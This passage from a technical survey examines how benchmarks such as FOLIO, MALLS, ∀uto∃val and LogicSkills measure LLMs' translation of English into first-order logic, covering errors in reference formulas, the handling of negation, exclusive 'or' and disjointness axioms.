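The error in the last two references is a confusion of "neither" with "not both". o3-mini put the negations in the right place in all four cases, but scored 0 because the references were wrong.

### The audit of FOLIO and MALLS

The wrong references led to a proper audit in June 2026. Two reviewers with training in logic went through FOLIO's validation portion and the first 100 pairs of the MALLS test set. They also looked at 213 Grade Grinder sentences as a control. Brunello and colleagues report these results:

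| | FOLIO | MALLS | Grade Grinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries reviewed | 275 | 100 | 213 |
| Wrong reference formula | 117 (42.5%) | 42 (42%) | 0 |
| Of these, errors of syntax | 29 | 3 | 0 |
| Of these, errors of meaning | 88 | 39 | 0 |
| Ambiguous sentence | 49 (17.8%) | 51 (51%) | 18 (8.5%) |
| Ambiguous sentence and wrong reference | 37 | 19 | 0 |

The exact counts depend partly on judgment. For 9.1% of FOLIO entries and 7% of MALLS entries, the reviewers disagreed about whether the formula was correct before they discussed their differences, and they disagreed slightly more often about ambiguity. But these disagreements are far too rare to explain the error rates.

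Many of the errors have nothing to do with negation. In the FOLIO story about a school club, one premise uses the constant highSchoolDance and the next uses highSchoolDances, which a solver treats as two different things. Another premise misspells Bonnie's name, so it makes a claim about someone else. In MALLS, the reference for "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities" reverses the implication, so it means every relaxing vacation includes both.

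FOLIO's labels also have errors. The reviewers corrected the labels of 17 of the 202 conclusions in the validation portion (8.4%). The answers Z3 derived from the original formulas differed from the stored labels 18% of the time, even though FOLIO was checked with an inference engine when it was made. About two of those 18 percentage points came from background knowledge that the stories leave unstated.

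### Scores after the corrections

Brunello and colleagues then had three models translate the same entries under the original and the corrected conditions.

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |

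The corrected runs also used a corrected ontology, so better references are not the only reason for the higher scores. In MALLS, for example, the reviewers split up predicates such as WorksInNewsIndustryAndReportsOnEvents.

Against the original references, a model that translated every sentence correctly would have scored at most 57.5% on FOLIO and 58% on MALLS. Gemma's 50.9% on FOLIO was only 6.6 points below that limit. Its 66% on MALLS was above the limit, so it must have reproduced at least eight formulas that the reviewers considered wrong. The original symbols may have led it to these formulas, since a predicate that combines two ideas leaves few ways to write the formula.

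Ambiguity also lowered the scores. On the unambiguous entries alone, Gemma scored 82.7% on FOLIO and 93.9% on MALLS with the corrected references. Its FOLIO scores imply that it matched about 187 of the 226 unambiguous entries but only 17 of the 49 ambiguous ones. Some of the other 32 translations may express legitimate readings that the reference does not represent. On MALLS, however, the weaker models GPT-4o-mini and Qwen both scored slightly lower on the unambiguous sentences (65.3%) than on the full set.

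None of these models was among the strongest available in late 2026. The newest, Gemma 4 31B, is small enough to run on a single graphics card, so leading models probably score higher.

### Sentences and stories

An error rate of 42.5% for FOLIO's references seems hard to reconcile with o3-mini matching 80% of them, partly because the two studies use different units. The 2025 study scored each sentence separately, while the audit treated all the premises of a story as one entry and counted it as wrong if any sentence had a wrong formula. The audit's 275 entries consist of 73 stories, with about six sentences each, and 202 single conclusions.

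Brunello and colleagues convert their per-entry figure to a per-sentence one. The entries contain about 73 × 6 + 202 = 640 sentences. If each of the 117 wrong entries has only one wrong sentence, 523 of the 640 references are correct, about 82%. The share is at most this high, because some stories, including the one about the school club, have several errors.

The result is close to o3-mini's 80%, and the audit presents the two as consistent. But if 18% of the references in the training portion were also wrong, those errors could explain nearly all of o3-mini's failures, whereas the earlier reading found a wrong reference in only 93 of 302 cases. The audit may have used a stricter standard. It counts missing information as an error, while the 2025 study separately lists incomplete references, such as one that doesn't say *Westworld* is a television series.

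The difference between sentences and stories matters for models too, as in the earlier example with 90% accuracy. If a model translates 94% of sentences correctly and its errors are independent, it would get all six sentences of a story right about 69% of the time (0.94⁶).

| Sentences correct | Six-sentence stories with no errors |
|---|---|
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 94% | 69% |
| 98% | 89% |
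| 99% | 94% |

To get 90% of such stories entirely right, a model would need to translate about 98.3% of sentences correctly.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A model that misuses a predicate in one sentence may misuse it throughout the story, which concentrates the errors in fewer stories. At 94% accuracy per sentence, the share of error-free stories could range from 64%, if no story had more than one error, to 94%, if every story with an error had one in every sentence.

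The same arithmetic applies to negation alone. If one sentence in five contains a negation and a model mistranslates 5% of these negations, 1% of all sentences would have a mistranslated negation, but about 6% of six-sentence stories would contain at least one.

### When the model has to choose the predicates

Scores are much lower if the model has to guess the names of the predicates. Vossel, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2025), in *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs*, trained six existing models further on about 36,000 sentence-formula pairs from MALLS and a similar dataset called Willow. They then tested them on 9,990 other pairs. The best of the six was Flan-T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters. They trained separate versions of it for different kinds of input:

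| Input to Flan-T5-XXL | Equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 38.8% |
| The sentence alone, with similar predicate names matched before scoring | 54.8% |
| The sentence and the exact list of predicates | 70.3% |
| The sentence and a list that also has predicates from five other formulas | 69.1% |

The extra predicates barely mattered, which is useful in practice, since a user may know the general vocabulary of a subject but not the predicates that a particular sentence needs. When a model predicted the list first, Flan-T5-XXL scored only 28.3%, worse than with no list. The dataset has more than 60,000 predicates, and one wrong guess makes a formula fail.

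Vossel and colleagues' model, Flan-T5-XXL, scored 70% with predicate lists. They write that this outperforms GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which did not receive the lists. The fair comparison is without the lists, where Flan-T5-XXL scored 38.8% and the other two, with a few examples in the prompt, scored about 18% each. Part of that gap reflects Flan-T5-XXL's training on the datasets' naming conventions. GPT-4o's low score is weak evidence about its ability to translate into logic, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 73% on FOLIO when it was given the symbols.

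Vossel and colleagues conclude that the models handle logical structure well and that choosing predicates is the main difficulty. The large gain from giving the models lists of predicates supports the second claim. But even with the exact list, about 30% of the formulas were not equivalent to the reference, and matching similar names made almost no difference. These failures must come from the structure of the formulas or from bad references.

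Bad references are certainly part of the explanation, because many of the test pairs come from MALLS. For example, MALLS pairs "A pineapple is a fruit with spiky skin" with a formula that means there is at least one such pineapple. Vossel and colleagues trained Flan-T5-XXL partly on such formulas, but they report that it correctly writes a formula about all pineapples. Scoring against the MALLS formula would count this as a mistake.

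The 54.8% may be somewhat unreliable for negation too, because the program matches predicates by spelling and could accept Active(x) where the reference has InActive(x).

### Why these scores give no error rate for negation

An overall score does not show how often a model gets negation wrong, because most of the sentences contain no negation. According to counts by Yang and colleagues, at most 421 of about 2,000 formulas (21%) in FOLIO contain a ¬, and at most 4,567 of 34,000 (13%) in the first version of MALLS.

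Let a be the share of all sentences that a model translates correctly and s the share that contain a negation. If all the failures are on sentences with a negation, the model's accuracy on those sentences is 1 − (1 − a)/s, or zero if this is negative. With a = 0.80 and s = 0.21, this is about 5%. If all the failures are on other sentences, the accuracy is 100%. An overall score of 80% is therefore compatible with any accuracy on negation from about 5% to 100%. A score of 94% still allows anything from 71% to 100%.

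Counting ¬ signs is also an imperfect way to find the relevant sentences. The count misses the negation in the predicate NoClass, a reference may lack a ¬ that it should have, and a model can add a "not" to a sentence that has none. The audit of the references does not count negation errors separately. Its categories of meaning errors include quantifier scope, missing information, wrongly restricted claims and general failures of logical structure, and a misplaced ¬ could fall under more than one of them.

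## Tests that generate or alter formulas

FOLIO appeared in 2022, so its sentences and formulas may be in the training data of newer models. A model could then reproduce a correctly negated formula from memory without translating the sentence. Tests that generate new formulas largely avoid this problem, since a random formula with 20 operators is almost certainly absent from the training data. Researchers can also generate a new set whenever a new model comes out.

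Generated formulas also let researchers change one operator at a time. In an ordinary dataset, sentences with "not" may differ from the others in length, vocabulary and subject as well, so a low score on them could have several causes. A program can instead produce pairs such as p ∧ q and p ∧ ¬q, which differ only in the negation.

### The round trip in ∀uto∃val

A test of translation also needs an English sentence for each formula. Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *∀uto∃val*, have the model write that sentence itself. Their test has four steps:

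1. A program builds a random formula from a small grammar. In propositional logic, it repeatedly joins two formulas with ∧ or ∨, or puts ¬ in front of one.
2. The model describes the formula in English without copying it.
3. The program clears the model's context, so the model no longer has the formula, and the model translates its own description back into logic.
4. A solver checks whether the new formula is equivalent to the original.

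The model passes if the two formulas are equivalent. Nobody has to write reference formulas, so the test cannot inherit errors like those in FOLIO.

Later in 2024, Karia, Bramblett and colleagues reported results for 17 models in *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*. The formulas had up to 40 operators in propositional logic and up to 37 in first-order logic, with about 500 formulas of each size. The table shows how often five of the models passed.

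| Model | First-order, up to 6 operators | First-order, up to 30 | Propositional, up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 32% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67% | 19% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 17% | 35% |
| Llama-3-70B | 49% | 15% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36% | 9% | 17% |

No model passed more than half the time on formulas with over 20 operators. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The first column is the most relevant to ordinary sentences, because few FOLIO premises have more than six operators.

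Even the short formulas are unlike most translations of English. The grammar has no →, so "Every bird is a mammal" could only appear as ∀x(¬Bird(x) ∨ Mammal(x)). It also produces formulas such as ∃x ¬P(a), where the quantifier has no effect.

Length alone does not explain the failures. Another set contains only formulas with a fixed pattern, in which groups of three variables joined by ∨ are themselves joined by ∧, and ¬ appears only before single variables. GPT-4o passed almost every time on this set, even with 59 operators, about 20 of which are negations if half the variables have a ¬. In the ordinary propositional formulas, ¬ can apply to a long expression that contains further negations, so the scope of the negations probably matters more than their number. The comparison somewhat favours the fixed-pattern set, because Karia and colleagues used it to tune their prompts.

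They also compared accuracy with the number of each operator. Propositional formulas made up almost entirely of ∧ and ∨ were easier to describe, but the models still had difficulty as the number of negations grew. Formulas with more negations also tend to have more operators overall, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of negation. A better one would keep the total number of operators constant.

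### Which step made the error

A failed round trip does not show whether the model misdescribed the formula or mistranslated the description. The examples that Karia and colleagues published include both kinds of error (descriptions shortened here):

| Original formula | Model's description | Formula after the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| ¬p11 ∧ ¬p8 | It is not the case that both p11 and p8 are true | ¬(p11 ∧ p8) |
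| ¬p3 ∧ ¬p7 | p3 is not true and p7 is also not true | ¬p3 ∨ ¬p7 |
| ¬p10 ∧ (¬p9 ∨ p7) | It is not the case that p10 is true and either p9 is false or p7 is true | ¬(p10 ∧ (¬p9 ∨ p7)) |
| ∀x ¬¬P(a) | For all x, it is not the case that P(a) is false | ∀x ¬(P(a) ∨ ¬P(a)) |

In the first row, the original formula means "neither p11 nor p8", but the description means "not both". The model then translated it correctly as ¬(p11 ∧ p8), so the error was in the description.

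In the second row, the description is correct but the model mistranslated it. The formula ¬p3 ∨ ¬p7 is equivalent to ¬(p3 ∧ p7) by De Morgan's laws, so this model also turned "neither" into "not both". The solver returns the same result in both cases, and only the English description shows which step went wrong.

The description in the third row is ambiguous. If "it is not the case" applies only to p10, the description matches the original formula, but the model applied the phrase to everything that follows. The original is true in three of the eight combinations of truth values, and the new formula is true in five. A comma after "p10 is true" would probably have helped.

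The last row has the most serious result. The original formula means that P(a) is true, and the description is clumsy but accurate. The model turned it into the negation of P(a) ∨ ¬P(a), which is a contradiction because P(a) ∨ ¬P(a) is always true. A solver given that contradiction as a premise could derive any conclusion.

Some failures involve variable names rather than negation. One model described ¬p2 ∧ p5 ∧ ¬p6 as a situation where the first proposition is false, the second true and the third false. This description kept the negations but omitted the variable names, and the model translated it back as ¬p ∧ q ∧ ¬r.

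*FOL2NS* (Jia, 2026) provides further evidence that describing formulas in words introduces errors. Jia trained T5, an older and much smaller language model, to turn formulas into sentences. Nearly all the sentences were grammatical, but fewer than half of the complex ones kept the full logical structure, and the model often wrote a plain "or" for ⊕. In one example, the formula means that a chef does not live in the zone or is not thoughtful, so one of the two descriptions could still be true of the chef. The model wrote that "the chef neither lives in the zone nor is thoughtful", which rules out both. This is the reverse of the error about p11 and p8.

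### Strengths and limits of round trips

A round trip is easy to repeat, accepts any equivalent formula and needs no human annotators. Some checking systems use a similar loop to repair translations. However, a round trip can be both too strict and too lenient as a measure of translation into logic.

The test is too strict because the model has to get two steps right. It must describe the formula correctly, which happens with probability p_I, and then translate that correct description correctly, which happens with probability p_A. If the model rarely passes by luck, its pass rate is about p_I × p_A. GPT-4o's 79% pass rate on short first-order formulas would then mean that p_A is between 79% and 100%. If the two steps are equally reliable, each succeeds about 89% of the time, since 0.89² ≈ 0.79.

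The FOLIO scores suggest that the description step affects the results. When Karia and colleagues had models translate FOLIO premises directly, GPT-4o matched 41% of the reference formulas and GPT-4o-mini matched 40%. On the round trip, the models scored 79% and 56%, a gap of 23 percentage points instead of one. Errors in the reference formulas may have hidden part of the models' difference in direct translation, but the round trip clearly measures more than translation into logic.

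It can also be too lenient, because a wrong description may still lead back to an equivalent formula. Karia and colleagues give the probability of this as (1 − p_I)(1 − p_A)p_H, where p_H is the chance that the second error restores the original meaning. If p_I and p_A are both 0.9 and p_H is 0.1, the probability is only 0.001.

This calculation treats the two errors as independent, but the same model makes both. Suppose a model treats "not both" as meaning "neither". It describes ¬p ∧ ¬q as "not both p and q", translates that description back into ¬p ∧ ¬q, and passes. If all its description errors are of this kind, the rate of false passes is 1 − p_I, which is 10% in the example rather than 0.1%. The model would still mistranslate a sentence in which a person used "not both" correctly.

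Karia and colleagues suggest translating each description back several times and comparing the results. This would expose lucky guesses but not a consistent misunderstanding, which would produce the same error every time. Having a different model translate the description back would be a stronger check, provided the two models do not share the misunderstanding.

Round-trip tests can also miss ambiguity. A model could describe ¬∀x(A(x) → B(x)) as "Every A is not B" and then translate that sentence back into the same formula. It would pass the test, although another reader might take the sentence to mean "No A is B".

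Finally, the descriptions need not be natural English. A model is not allowed to copy the formula, but it can spell it out in words, as in "the conjunction of the negation of p11 and the negation of p8". This description is accurate and easy to translate back, but success with it shows little about how the model handles "neither ... nor". One of the sample descriptions in the prompts is worded in much the same way.

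### Choosing among altered formulas

The 2025 study by Brunello and colleagues keeps the human-written sentences of Grade Grinder and FOLIO and alters their formulas. For each sentence, a program generates up to eight wrong formulas, each with one change to the reference formula. It replaces a connective, switches a quantifier, or adds or removes a ¬ in front of an atomic formula. The model then picks the formula closest in meaning to the sentence. With nine options, random guessing would succeed 11% of the time.

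For "Tom likes every cat that is red", one wrong option could be ∀x((cat(x) ∧ red(x)) → ¬like(Tom, x)), which means that Tom likes no red cat. A model must detect the single ¬ to reject this option.

On the Grade Grinder sentences, o3-mini chose the reference formula 100% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 88%, slightly better than when they had to write the formula themselves (94% and 84%). This is a strong result for o3-mini, since some of the wrong options differed from the right one only in a negation. The overall scores do not show how many of GPT-4o-mini's wrong choices were due to negation.

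Brunello and colleagues argue that memorisation is much less of a problem here, because the program creates the wrong options when the test is run. But the right option is still the stored reference, so a model that had memorised FOLIO could recognise it. The Grade Grinder results are more convincing, because that corpus is not public. o3-mini also scored higher on Grade Grinder than on FOLIO (100% compared with 95%), the opposite of what we would expect if it had memorised FOLIO.

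Errors in FOLIO's reference formulas can cause a correct translation to be listed as a wrong option. For "Each building is tall", the stored formula means that no building is tall. Removing its ¬ produces the correct translation, but a model that chose it would be marked wrong. Similarly, FOLIO's formula for "Some musicians love music" is ∃x(Musician(x) → Love(x, music)), and replacing → with ∧ corrects it.

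A second version of the test gives the options in stilted English, such as "For any x, if x is a cat and x is red, then Tom likes x". Each model scored within two percentage points of its score with formulas, so the logical notation does not seem to have been an obstacle.

### Does the negation belong last?

The ranking test asks the models to put seven formulas in order, from the closest in meaning to the sentence to the furthest from it. The seven are:

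- the reference φ
- an equivalent formula, made by applying a rule such as one of De Morgan's laws
- three altered formulas
- ¬φ
- ¬φ rewritten in negation normal form

A model has to put the reference and its equivalent in the first two places and the two negated versions in the last two. Random guessing would get each pair right once in 21 attempts on average. The table shows the results on Grade Grinder formulas.

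| | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the reference (selection test) | 88% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Ranked both equivalent formulas first | 57% | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Ranked both negated versions last | 51% | 56% | 62% | 91% |
| Got both pairs right | 32% | 46% | 57% | 89% |

All four models had more trouble with the last two places than with the first two. This may reflect a weakness with negation, or the negated versions may not belong at the bottom.

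One way to measure the similarity of two formulas is to count the situations in which they have the same truth value. In the earlier domain of two objects, "Every bird is a mammal" and its contradictory, "Not every bird is a mammal", agree in none of the 16 situations. The table compares this count with the counts for formulas that a single change can produce.

| Formula | Agrees with ∀x(Bird(x) → Mammal(x)) in (of 16) |
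|---|---|
| ∀x(Bird(x) ↔ Mammal(x)) | 11 |
| ∃x(Bird(x) → Mammal(x)) | 10 |
| ∀x(Bird(x) ∧ Mammal(x)) | 8 |
| ∀x(Bird(x) ∨ Mammal(x)) | 6 |
| ∀x(¬Bird(x) → Mammal(x)) | 6 |
| ∀x(Bird(x) → ¬Mammal(x)) | 6 |
| ¬∀x(Bird(x) → Mammal(x)) | 0 |

The same is true of any formula, because its contradictory never has the same truth value, so no other formula can be further from it. The ranking rule is correct by this measure.

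Other measures give a different order. The second-to-last formula in the table means "No bird is a mammal", which is a contrary of "Every bird is a mammal" if there are any birds. If there are ten birds and none is a mammal, all ten would have to change to make "Every bird is a mammal" true. If "Not every bird is a mammal" is true, changing one bird could be enough. By this measure "none" is further from "all" than "not all" is, and many people would probably rank them that way. A model that did so would lose the point even if it understood all three formulas.

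The rule also has a problem with atomic formulas, which make up 14% of the FOLIO references. The only possible change to Cube(a) is to add a ¬, so the altered formula is identical to the negation. Unless the program removes such duplicates, a model has no logical basis for choosing which of the identical formulas to put last.

The results for embedding models are another reason for caution, because they show that a model can do well on the negation measure without reliably identifying equivalent formulas. These models convert a text into a list of numbers, and Brunello and colleagues ranked the formulas by how close their numbers were to the sentence's. With a suitable instruction, Qwen3-Embedding-8B put both negated versions last for 86% of the FOLIO sentences, slightly more often than o3-mini (85%). But it put the two equivalent formulas first for only 41% of the sentences, compared with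 94% for o3-mini.

GPT-4o-mini's 51% is therefore not evidence that it misunderstands half of all negations. Its 57% for equivalent formulas is more informative, because equivalent formulas should rank first by any reasonable measure of meaning. The model often recognised the right formula but not a rewritten version of it. In 31% of FOLIO cases, it picked the reference in the selection test but failed to rank the two equivalent formulas first.

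### Sentences generated together with their formulas

A program can also generate the sentence and its formula together, which avoids both human annotation and a model's description. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) does this with sentence patterns, each paired with a logical form. The patterns include "every", "no", "not all", "only" and "if ... then", and the program can combine them into longer sentences. Each formula uses at most two variables, so a solver can in principle always decide whether two formulas are equivalent.

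Every sentence exists in plain English and in a version with nonsense words from Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". For example, "No humans chased Alfred" becomes "No borogoves snicker-snacked Zindle". The logic is the same, but the model cannot use its knowledge of humans and chasing.

In the symbolization task, which is another name for logical translation, the model receives a sentence and a list of symbols with their meanings. One of the sentences is "Not all raths will whiffle and no toves chortled at Bungo". With more readable names for the symbols, a correct answer is:

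¬∀x(Rath(x) → Whiffle(x)) ∧ ¬∃x(Tove(x) ∧ ChortledAt(x, bungo))

The first negation leaves open whether some raths will whiffle, while the second rules out any tove that chortled at Bungo. A model that wrote ∀x(Rath(x) → ¬Whiffle(x)) for the first half would have replaced "not all" with "no".

Rabern and colleagues tested two other skills. In the validity task, the model reads several premises in English or nonsense words and decides which of six conclusions must be true. In the countermodel task, it receives an invalid argument in symbols and must describe a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For example, "Every F is G" and "a is G" do not entail "a is F". One countermodel has two objects that are both G, but only one is F, and a is the other.

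The table shows the scores of nine models, which the researchers tested in 2025. The validity scores are for plain English.

| Model | Symbolization, English | Symbolization, nonsense words | Validity | Countermodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 82% | 97% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 81% | 80% | 76% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 76% | 94% | 13% |
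| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 71% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 74% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69% | 66% | 86% | 12% |
| Phi-4 | 57% | 51% | 73% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 14% | 45% | 0% |

The average symbolization score was 68% in English and 66% with nonsense words, so the models mostly relied on sentence structure rather than familiar facts. In the first ∀uto∃val study, by contrast, models did worse with English names than with artificial ones. They sometimes swapped predicates and objects, for instance turning stew(Deane) into Deane(stew). The list of symbols in LogicSkills makes such mistakes less likely.

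The models got 1,775 of the 5,400 symbolizations wrong. Of these, 46.9% (about 830 formulas, or 15% of all answers) were well formed but had the wrong meaning. The rest had faults that a solver would normally reject, such as unbalanced brackets or a predicate with the wrong number of arguments. The well-formed errors are more dangerous because a solver would accept them. They include any "no" that should have been "not all", but the published scores do not separate the sentence types.

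Seven of the nine models scored at least ten percentage points higher on validity than on symbolization in English, though DeepSeek-Chat did better on symbolization. Rabern and colleagues take the overall pattern as a sign that the models judge arguments by surface features rather than by following logical rules. The scores alone do not establish this, because the tasks differ in difficulty. The validity task only requires choosing from six conclusions, while one misplaced bracket can make a formula wrong. A model could also reason carefully in English without writing a formula.

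Qwen3-32B was the only model that did well on all three tasks, and its reasoning was on average 7.5 times as long as the other models'. The other models' low countermodel scores may therefore be partly due to their shorter reasoning.

The researchers also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 100,000 symbolization examples. Its symbolization score rose by 80.7 percentage points, while its validity score fell by 4.3. Such a large gain suggests that the generator's sentence patterns are fairly easy to learn, and the gain may not carry over to sentences written by people. The drop in validity would matter little in a system that leaves the reasoning to a solver. But a model can be much better at one skill than the other, so its success at judging arguments in English is weak evidence that it can translate them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, got 94% of the validity questions right but mistranslated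 about a quarter of the English sentences.

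## Disjointness, exclusive "or" and complement

"No bird is a mammal" states disjointness explicitly, and a model can translate the "no" with a ¬. Other sentences only suggest that two classes don't overlap, so the translator has to decide whether the formula should rule out an overlap. Brunello and colleagues describe six common types of ambiguity in their audit of FOLIO and MALLS, three of which involve disjointness or complement.

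### "Either A or B"

The audit's example is "Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds", which has two possible formulas:

- ∀x(PetOfPeter(x) → (Monkey(x) ∨ Bird(x)))
- ∀x(PetOfPeter(x) → (Monkey(x) ⊕ Bird(x)))

Both formulas imply that if one of Peter's pets is not a monkey, it is a bird. Only the formula with ⊕ also implies that if it is a monkey, it is not a bird. This makes the two classes complements among Peter's pets, although an animal that is not Peter's could still be both or neither.

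Brunello and colleagues always choose the exclusive reading of "or" and flag the sentence as ambiguous. A model that writes ∨ therefore scores 0, even though they consider the inclusive reading defensible.

Brunello and colleagues treat a similar sentence differently in their earlier 2025 study. FOLIO contains "An APP is either related to YouTube or Instagram", with the reference ∀x(Youtube(x) ∨ Instagram(x)), which is wrong because it applies to everything in the domain, not only apps. o3-mini wrote ∀x(App(x) → (Youtube(x) ∨ Instagram(x))), which the study lists as a correct translation that failed because of the faulty reference. Under the audit's convention, it would fail even against a corrected reference because it uses ∨ instead of ⊕.

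The choice between ⊕ and ∨ makes no difference if the two options contradict each other. In the FOLIO story about a school club, one premise is that Bonnie is either both engaged with school events and a student, or neither. With E for "engaged" and S for "student", the corrected formula has the form (E ∧ S) ⊕ (¬E ∧ ¬S). Replacing ⊕ with ∨ gives an equivalent formula, since E cannot be both true and false.

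An exclusive reading makes little sense under a negation. The 2025 study includes a sample translation of "Neither A nor C is left to either C or B". The part about A is ¬LeftOf(A, C) ∧ ¬LeftOf(A, B), which is equivalent to ¬(LeftOf(A, C) ∨ LeftOf(A, B)). With ⊕ in place of ∨, the second formula would also be true if A were to the left of both C and B, which is not what the sentence means.

Using ⊕ instead of ∨ in the conclusion of a rule makes the rule stronger, as with Peter's pets, but using it in the condition makes the rule weaker. "If A ⊕ B, then C" doesn't apply to anything that is both A and B, while "if A ∨ B, then C" does. FOLIO's original formula for the club's "young children and teenagers" has ⊕ in the condition, and the auditors changed it to ∨. A rule that covers young children and teenagers should still apply to someone who is both.

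### Lists of categories

A related ambiguity arises when a sentence divides a class into categories. The audit's example is that machine learning algorithms "can be categorized as" supervised learning, unsupervised learning and reinforcement learning. If the categories may overlap, the formula is:

∀x(MLA(x) ↔ (SL(x) ∨ UL(x) ∨ RL(x)))

If SL, UL and RL may not overlap, the translation also needs a disjointness statement for each pair: ¬(SL(x) ∧ UL(x)), ¬(SL(x) ∧ RL(x)) and ¬(UL(x) ∧ RL(x)), for every x. Brunello and colleagues allow overlap here unless the sentence explicitly says that the options are incompatible, which is the reverse of the convention for "either ... or".

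| Sentence | Model's formula | Score under the audit's convention |
|---|---|---|
| Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds | allows overlap (∨) | 0 |
| Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds | rules out overlap (⊕) | 1 |
| Algorithms can be categorized as A, B and C | allows overlap | 1 |
| Algorithms can be categorized as A, B and C | rules out overlap | 0 |

A model that reads both kinds of sentence the same way will get one kind wrong, so to score well on both it has to switch readings as the auditors do. The auditors had to choose a reading, and their flags let other researchers exclude these sentences or choose differently. But a 0 on a flagged sentence is weak evidence that the model misunderstood it.

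Gemma 4 31B's published scores on MALLS imply that it made the same choice as the auditors for 40 of the 51 ambiguous sentences, a much higher share than in FOLIO. These counts combine all six types of ambiguity, so they don't show how often Gemma chose ⊕.

### The exclusive "or" with three options

A ⊕ B is true when exactly one of A and B is true, but a longer chain of ⊕ is true whenever an odd number of its parts are true. A ⊕ B ⊕ C is therefore also true when all three parts are true, because A ⊕ B is then false, and false ⊕ true is true. This makes it an incorrect translation of "exactly one of A, B and C".

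| Options | Rows of the truth table | Rows where exactly one is true | Rows where the ⊕ chain is true | Pairs of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 512 | 45 |

One extra row in the truth table affects what a solver can derive. Suppose Rex is exactly one of a cat, a dog and a rabbit, and a model writes Cat(rex) ⊕ Dog(rex) ⊕ Rabbit(rex). If the text adds that Rex is a cat, the solver should derive that he is not a dog, but it can't because the formula allows him to be all three. If the text wrongly states that Rex is a cat and a dog, the solver should find a contradiction, but instead it derives that he is also a rabbit.

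A correct formula says that at least one option is true and rules out each pair:

(A ∨ B ∨ C) ∧ ¬(A ∧ B) ∧ ¬(A ∧ C) ∧ ¬(B ∧ C)

The ⊕ chain agrees with this formula on seven of the eight truth-table rows, so its LE score is 0.875, but a solver that tests for equivalence gives it 0.

Missing parentheses can cause another error. In the order of operations that Brunello and colleagues use in the audit, ⊕ binds more loosely than every other connective, including →. Without the inner parentheses, the exclusive formula about Peter's pets becomes:

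∀x(PetOfPeter(x) → Monkey(x) ⊕ Bird(x))

The solver parses this as ∀x((PetOfPeter(x) → Monkey(x)) ⊕ Bird(x)). For anything that is not Peter's pet, the implication is true, so Bird(x) must be false. The formula therefore implies that every bird in the domain is Peter's pet.

FOLIO's original formula for one premise about the school club has the same form. Under the audit's order of operations, it implies that nobody outside the club is an inactive and disinterested member of the community. The corrected version adds the parentheses. A parser that gives ⊕ a higher priority would have read the original as intended, so a dataset needs a stated order of operations.

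The 2025 test can't show how often models make these mistakes. Brunello and colleagues removed 102 of the 1,667 FOLIO premises (6%) because their reference formulas contain ⊕, an operator that the Grade Grinder formulas never use. If those premises had been included, o3-mini's 80% score on FOLIO could have been anywhere from about 75%, with all of them wrong, to about 81%, with all of them right.

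The sentence about apps stayed in because the filter removed formulas with ⊕, not sentences with "either ... or". A model that translated its "or" as exclusive would have failed, even if it had also restricted the claim to apps.

### Disjointness that nobody states

Writers rarely mention that a cube is not a tetrahedron, so a solver often needs a background axiom such as the survey's ∀x(Cube(x) → ¬Tet(x)).

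Stating that k classes are all disjoint from one another takes k(k − 1)/2 axioms, one for each pair. The three shapes in Tarski's World (cubes, tetrahedra and dodecahedra) need three axioms, but ten animal species need 45. If a model had a 99% chance of writing each axiom correctly and its errors were independent, it would get all 45 right only 64% of the time. A program that generates the axioms from a list of classes would be more reliable.

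These axioms don't guarantee that every object belongs to one of the classes. A solver needs one more axiom, ∀x(Cube(x) ∨ Tet(x) ∨ Dodec(x)), to conclude that an object that is neither a cube nor a tetrahedron is a dodecahedron.

Background axioms also affect the scores. When Brunello and colleagues compared Grade Grinder formulas in the audit, they gave the Z3 solver 41 axioms about Tarski's World. These include axioms that the shapes are disjoint and that the sizes are disjoint. Another axiom expresses a complement: one of two objects is larger than the other exactly when they are not the same size. The researchers added no axioms for FOLIO or MALLS.

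The axioms rule out an object that is both a cube and a tetrahedron. This makes Cube(a) ∨ Tet(a) and Cube(a) ⊕ Tet(a) equivalent, so a model can use either to translate "A is either a cube or a tetrahedron". The sentence about Peter's pets has the same structure, but no axiom says that a monkey can't be a bird. Z3 therefore treats the inclusive and exclusive translations as different, and the model's score depends on how its formula treats an animal that is both, although no such animal exists. Adding the axiom would remove this problem.

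The extra axioms caused Z3 to exceed its limit of 30 seconds per comparison on 0.4% of the Grade Grinder sentences, but on none of the FOLIO or MALLS sentences.

If a disjointness axiom is missing, the solver usually answers Unknown to a question that a reader could answer. If a model adds a false one, such as "No student is an employee", and the text says that Ann is both, the premises contradict each other and every conclusion follows. Leaving out a doubtful disjointness axiom is therefore safer than adding it, especially for roles that people can combine.

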